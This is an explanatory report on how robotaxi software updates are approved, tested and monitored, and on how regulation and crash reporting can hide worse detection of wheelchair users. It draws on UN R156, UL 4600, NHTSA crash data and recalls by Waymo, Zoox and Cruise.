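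Not every update needs fresh approval. The maker has to notify the authority of a change that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents. The authority can then decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or ask for a new test report. A retrained pedestrian detector could well have to be reported if it changes how an approved braking system performs. The maker first decides whether to report an update, and the authority periodically checks those decisions, including decisions not to report. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, calls this approach "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

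The regulation also requires a car to be able to restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air installation fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't make the manufacturer roll back an update that installs correctly but causes the car to fail to detect wheelchair users.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* lists amendments that countries have since agreed on. Under the amended version, makers that update registered vehicles need a software identification number for each approval they assess, which should make it easier to tell which software a car was running. Guidance proposed in April 2026 on how to show compliance is not mandatory.

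ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), is the international standard that most closely matches the regulation. It covers how organisations manage, assemble and deploy updates, but not how they develop the software for a vehicle's functions. A company could therefore follow the standard closely and still release a worse detector.

Regulation 156 doesn't require makers to report detection rates by mobility aid or for any other subgroup, and no other rule on updates seems to either. A maker could report that its pedestrian detection had improved overall, as in the invented example, without mentioning wheelchair users. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, where most of the robotaxis discussed here operate. American makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes afterwards through safety recalls.

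Regulators could close part of this gap without requiring a particular technology. They could require makers to include results for each subgroup, with the number of people tested, in the records they already keep for each update. Auditors could then at least see if a company had tested only 50 wheelchair users.

### Waiting for more evidence or shipping the fix

Every extra check delays improvements as well as regressions. In a fleet that meets two million pedestrians a day, the new release in the invented example would miss 4,000 fewer people on foot each day than the current one, but 200 more wheelchair users. Delaying it by two weeks would cause 56,000 extra misses of people on foot and prevent 2,800 misses of wheelchair users. Most of these misses would not lead to a collision. If only the total number of misses mattered, the company should release the update at once.

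The simple count doesn't show who bears the risk. For someone on foot, the update lowers the chance of a miss by 0.2 percentage points per encounter. For a wheelchair user, it raises that chance by five points, when it was already five times as high as for someone on foot. If the company could retrain the detector within two weeks and keep both groups safe, it should also be comparing the update with that retrained version. For a general improvement like this one, holding the release seems better.

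Urgent fixes need faster checks, because each day of delay leaves a known danger on the road. Engineers can speed up the checks by keeping the fix small and leaving other improvements for the next regular release. Waymo's school-bus hotfix and its construction-zone update both included other changes, which gave engineers more to test. The subgroup test and the replay of past failures can both run overnight, so there is little reason to skip them even for an urgent fix. It makes more sense to shorten shadow mode and the early rollout stages.

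The company can also reduce the danger while it prepares the fix. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving in May 2026, after seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in a single day, and began sending out an update about four weeks later. Cars can't avoid every street where they might meet a wheelchair user, but they can drive more slowly. At 30 km/h instead of 40, a car braking gently needs about nine metres less to stop, which gives a weaker detector more time to find someone at the kerb.

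## Watching the fleet after release and correcting what it shows

Once a release is running on the whole fleet, the cars encounter people no tester thought to include, such as someone in a powered wheelchair towing a friend in a manual one. They also encounter common and rare kinds of pedestrian in their true proportions, which a test sample can only approximate. But the company learns from an encounter only if something brings it to the company's attention, and there may be very few encounters with the rarest groups.

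### What four million miles can show

Suppose a small operator's cars drive 4 million miles on each release and meet one wheelchair user every 1,000 miles, for a total of 4,000 encounters. If the operator could check them all and found that the cars had detected everyone in time, it would have good evidence that the miss rate for wheelchair users was below 1 in 1,000.

If 1 in 500 of these people moves backwards, the cars meet only eight who do. Even if the release detects all eight, its true miss rate for people who move this way could be as high as about 31% (the 95% upper limit).

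Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 encounters without a miss, and this operator would need more than 37 releases to collect them. It can't simply add the releases together, because each one is different software. The larger fleet of 4,000 cars in the earlier examples, working in busier streets, would meet about 480 people moving backwards in two months, enough to lower the limit to about 0.6% if the cars missed none of them.

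These limits assume the operator knows about every miss, but a miss without a crash may leave no record. Suppose one miss in 100 ends in a collision. A release that missed all eight people moving backwards would still have a 92% chance of causing no collision with any of them. An operator that counted only crashes would probably conclude nothing was wrong.

Some people also rarely meet the cars. A robotaxi fleet that works mainly in a city centre may hardly ever pass a care home in the suburbs. If wheelchair users avoid crossing in front of driverless cars because they don't trust them, the fleet will encounter them less often and its record will look better.

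### Finding misses that didn't end in a crash

A crash is the hardest signal to overlook. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that one of the company's cars made contact with a young pedestrian in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day, and the agency said it intended to investigate. But crashes with pedestrians are so rare that a company also needs more frequent signals.

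Hard braking in a car's log can be a sign that the car detected someone late. A car travelling at 40 km/h that first detects a wheelchair user 15 metres away has to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to avoid her. If hard braking is three times as common around wheelchair users as around other pedestrians, the detector is probably finding them late. Hard braking can't be used to find the worst cases, because a car that never detects someone doesn't brake for her.

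Remote assistance has a similar gap. When the software can't determine what to do, the car can request advice from a person in a control room. A cluster of requests about people with walkers would be a useful lead. But when the software makes a mistake with high confidence, like the one Treviranus described, the car doesn't send a request.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal missed detections that neither braking nor remote assistance would. To find them, the company can reuse the trigger that saves training clips whenever lidar shows something solid but the detector reports nothing, as long as it has enough reviewers to look through the clips.

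Of the signals discussed here, only complaints come from outside the car. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports a dispute about a crossing in San Francisco in August. Ben Fisher said a Waymo car moved towards his two-year-old daughter after she fell, and stopped about 13 feet (four metres) away after he pushed her stroller in front of it. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had already stopped by then. The incident was reported to Waymo, the police and the city's 311 line, and Fisher said a passenger in the car also reported it.

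The car's recordings could probably settle who was right, but Waymo holds them. Complaints also depend on people noticing the danger and knowing whom to tell. A blind pedestrian may not realise how close a car came or know which company it belonged to. An online form that asks for the car's number plate will miss some of the people whose experiences matter most here.

The company also needs to check a random sample of encounters, including ones where nothing seemed to go wrong. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a month with few flagged errors means that the detector is working or that the signals meant to flag its errors are failing.

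### Attaching a limit to each claim

Companies can use UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, to turn these signals into decisions. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. Under the standard, a company makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a limit to a claim in that argument. If the measurement passes the limit, the claim no longer holds and the company has to find out why, even if there has been no crash.

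For example, a company might claim that its cars detect wheelchair users too late to brake gently in at most 5 of every 1,000 encounters. Annotators check 1,000 encounters on a new release and find 12 late detections. If the true rate were 5 in 1,000, 12 or more late detections would occur by chance only about once in 180 such checks. The claim is probably false, and the company can act before a late detection leads to an injury.

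Engineers can use indicators to check their assumptions as well as the software's performance. For example, they may have assumed that nobody in a wheelchair travels faster than 15 km/h. If the fleet starts recording powered chairs at 20 km/h, they need to review the prediction software even if it hasn't yet mispredicted anyone's movements.

UL 4600 is voluntary, and companies choose most of their own indicators and limits. A company could follow the standard and still track late detections for pedestrians only as a single group, which would hide a decline for wheelchair users just as an overall detection rate does.

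### What US crash reports record

In the United States, makers and operators of automated vehicles have to report crashes to the government. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or sent to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a "vulnerable road user" is hit. The order's definition of that term explicitly includes people travelling in wheelchairs.

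The duty covers only physical impacts that cause damage, injury or death, or allegedly do so. If a wheelchair user swerves away from a robotaxi and tips over at the kerb without any vehicle touching her, the company doesn't have to report it under this order. Fisher's complaint wouldn't qualify either. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them another way.

The order mentions wheelchair users, but the published data has no field that identifies them. The field list in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* gives three options for a non-motorist the vehicle hit: pedestrian, cyclist or other. That list predates the current order, but a crash report from July 2026 copied by The Machine Record still has the heading "non-motorist: cyclist", so the categories still seem to be in use. One company could record a wheelchair user as "pedestrian" and another as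 "other". A separate field records whether the person was crossing the road, waiting to cross or moving along it, but not what they were using to get around.

Anyone looking for crashes involving mobility aids therefore has to search the written narratives. A search for "scooter" will also bring up electric scooters and mopeds, "walker" will match "dog walker", and "cane" will match "hurricane". Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a narrative confidential, and several reports may describe the same crash. A narrative that mentions only "a pedestrian" may be about someone in a wheelchair. A search can therefore find some of these crashes, but an empty result wouldn't show that none had happened.

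The narratives also help separate detection faults from other causes of a crash. In the July report, from Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stopped Waymo car. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. A simple count would include this as a crash between a robotaxi and a cyclist, although it is not evidence of a fault in the robotaxi's detection.

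Reading every narrative takes a lot of work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this by hand to compare robotaxis with human drivers and concluded that the method was "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Linking a crash to a particular release is also hard, because the public data gives only the month of each crash and companies can ask to keep the software version confidential.

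Records of crashes involving human drivers are slightly better in this respect. An NHTSA survey of police crash forms lists a category called "other pedestrian", which covers people in wheelchairs along with skaters and others. The agency's main crash databases also have separate codes for people on motorised and non-motorised "personal conveyances", according to an NHTSA coding guide. Mixing wheelchair users with skaters is far from ideal, and Kraemer and Benton found that police often leave the wheelchair out altogether. NHTSA could easily improve on this in the robotaxi reports by adding one field with options for a wheelchair, mobility scooter, walker, crutches, cane, none and unknown. The company could usually fill it in by watching the car's video.

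### A better record with pedestrians overall

The best evidence that robotaxis make streets safer for pedestrians comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Seven of their crashes injured pedestrians. Human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 93% lower. Waymo (2026) announced this figure in September.

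Waymo counted its own injury crashes from its reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it used police records from the same areas, left out freeways, and adjusted the rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. That adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human figure would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower.

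Chance also matters, because seven is a small number. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 crashes over this distance. If the human figure of 93 is treated as exact, Waymo's rate would be between 84% and 97% lower, a very large improvement at either end of the range.

The company chose these methods and did the calculation itself, so an independent study is useful. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The study gives no separate rate for pedestrians, and no rate for other companies because they don't publish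 how far they drive.

None of this shows whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers for wheelchair users. Wheelchair users make up between 1% and 2% of the pedestrians human drivers kill. If they make up the same share of those injured, human drivers would have injured only one or two of them over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Suppose the expected number is 1.4 and none of Waymo's seven crashes involved a wheelchair user. Zero crashes would be consistent with a true average of up to three, so Waymo's cars could still be twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are. Waymo would need to drive about 580 million miles without injuring a wheelchair user to show that its cars are any safer.

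Even that calculation needs a reliable human rate for comparison, and police records are too incomplete to provide one. It also combines many releases into one record. A new release that drove 4 million miles and injured pedestrians at ten times Waymo's average rate would add only about one crash to the total, so the overall record would still look excellent when the company replaced that release.

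A good overall safety record still matters for wheelchair users. Like everyone else, they benefit when cars keep to the speed limit and no driver is drunk or looking at a phone, and these advantages may well outweigh weaker detection of wheelchair users. But wheelchair users could be safer than they are with human drivers and still benefit much less than people on foot.

### From an incident to a recall

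A US vehicle maker has five working days to tell NHTSA after deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how much can depend on recordings from outside the company. A video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, and cameras on school buses in Austin recorded further violations. Later incidents in Austin suggest that Waymo's fix didn't fully solve the problem.

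If the same prediction fault had affected wheelchair users instead of school buses, it might have taken much longer to discover, because wheelchair users don't have cameras that automatically record every car that fails to stop.

Waymo's recall over construction zones followed a similar course. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that it came after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo completed the recall by updating the whole fleet in June, but its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. The update may not have covered every arrangement of cones, or a later release may have undone part of it, and outsiders can't tell which.

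A Zoox recall is more relevant to unusual pedestrians. On 8 May 2025, one of the company's robotaxis braked to give way at an intersection in San Francisco, and someone on an electric scooter ran into it. The rider fell beside the vehicle, which then started moving again and completed its turn without touching the rider again. Later that month, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and updated their software to better track people very close to the vehicle and to stop it from moving off after such a collision.

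Someone lying beside a wheel has an unusual outline, and the bodywork may hide them from some of the sensors. A wheelchair user whose chair tips over at the kerb could end up in the same position. The hazard predates 2025. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

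The two crashes differed in important ways, but any company that had read about Cruise's could have added tests with a person on the ground. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Zoox's fix has worked, because no operator publishes how often someone falls beside one of its vehicles. A lack of further incidents might mean only that such falls are rare.

### Duties to monitor and report

US law relies mostly on crash reports, recalls and investigations. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many wheelchair users they encounter, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for any group. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting requirement expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the order, unless the agency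 renews it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on paper. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average human driver's, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and report on it every year. It can require companies to share information, and it can appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or to give false safety information.

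Most of this system isn't operating yet, and the government plans to complete it in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run passenger services under a separate permit scheme. Permit holders must publish reports on what they do to meet the needs of older and disabled passengers. A company could describe its ramps and audio announcements without saying how reliably its cars detect disabled people crossing the road.

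In January 2026, a UN working group approved the text of a regulation on automated driving systems, separate from the UN rules on software updates. It requires a maker to monitor its vehicles in use, report serious safety events to the approval authority and send regular reports on the system's performance. Unlike the US order, it covers more than crashes and makes monitoring part of a vehicle's approval. But the authority still depends heavily on what the maker detects. If the software never detects a wheelchair user and she gets out of the way herself, the incident is unlikely to appear in any report.

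None of the three systems appears to require companies to report detection or injury rates by mobility aid. Britain could add this requirement most easily, because its government is still working out the details. A short table of results would reveal very little about how the software works, though companies may object that their rivals would learn from it.

### What disability organisations ask for

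In the brief for DREDF, Moura asks for better reporting after release but argues that preventing bias and other risks in these vehicles should take priority over correcting them afterwards. This argument is strong for pedestrians because their first evidence of a fault may be an injury, whereas a job applicant rejected by a biased program can appeal. Monitoring can find hazards that no one anticipated, but it doesn't justify releasing software that a company hasn't tested on wheelchair users.

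Moura also wants outside audits by disabled people and by experts who had no part in developing the software. The brief recommends training data that covers many kinds of disability and people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, with safeguards against using artificial data in place of real people. It also recommends that, where possible, companies publish their algorithms and make them interpretable.

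Publishing the algorithms would probably help less than the other measures. An outsider couldn't tell from a neural network's code and weights alone whether it detects someone in a reclining wheelchair. They would need to run it on suitable recordings, and a company could let auditors do that without publishing anything. An audit would also address another of Moura's concerns, that the burden of proof shouldn't fall on the people most affected. A wheelchair user would struggle to prove a near miss with only her memory and perhaps a witness, because the company holds the recordings from every sensor.

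Moura acknowledges that collecting more data on disabled people carries risks, because they already face too much surveillance and could face discrimination if the data leaks. Sorting a fleet's monitoring data by mobility aid carries the same risks, though a company can keep the counts and delete most of the clips.

Campaigners in London disagree about how much driverless taxis will help. Giles quotes Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, who welcomes the prospect of taxis with no driver to refuse a guide dog but worries about losing drivers' help with ramps and luggage. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University, objects to what they call the "disability diversion", in which companies answer criticism by pointing to the benefits for disabled people. Williams thinks the real problem is inaccessible public transport. Joseph Wilk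 wants the government to make accessibility compulsory.

The companies' published answers mostly describe real benefits to passengers, including blind people who can travel without relying on a driver, rather than effects on people outside the car. For people outside the car, Waymo points to its research on crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and on how riders of electric scooters and single-wheel boards move. It also names three community groups it works with, which represent cyclists, walkers and street-safety campaigners. Waymo's article also mentions roof icons that show pedestrians the car is giving way to them, but blind pedestrians can't see these.

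To start the kind of audit Moura proposes, auditors, some of them disabled, could choose 500 encounters with wheelchair users at random from the fleet's recordings, using a search that doesn't depend on the car's own detector. If they found no late detections, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. They could repeat the audit after each major release and ask people who use unusual chairs or move in unusual ways what else to look for.
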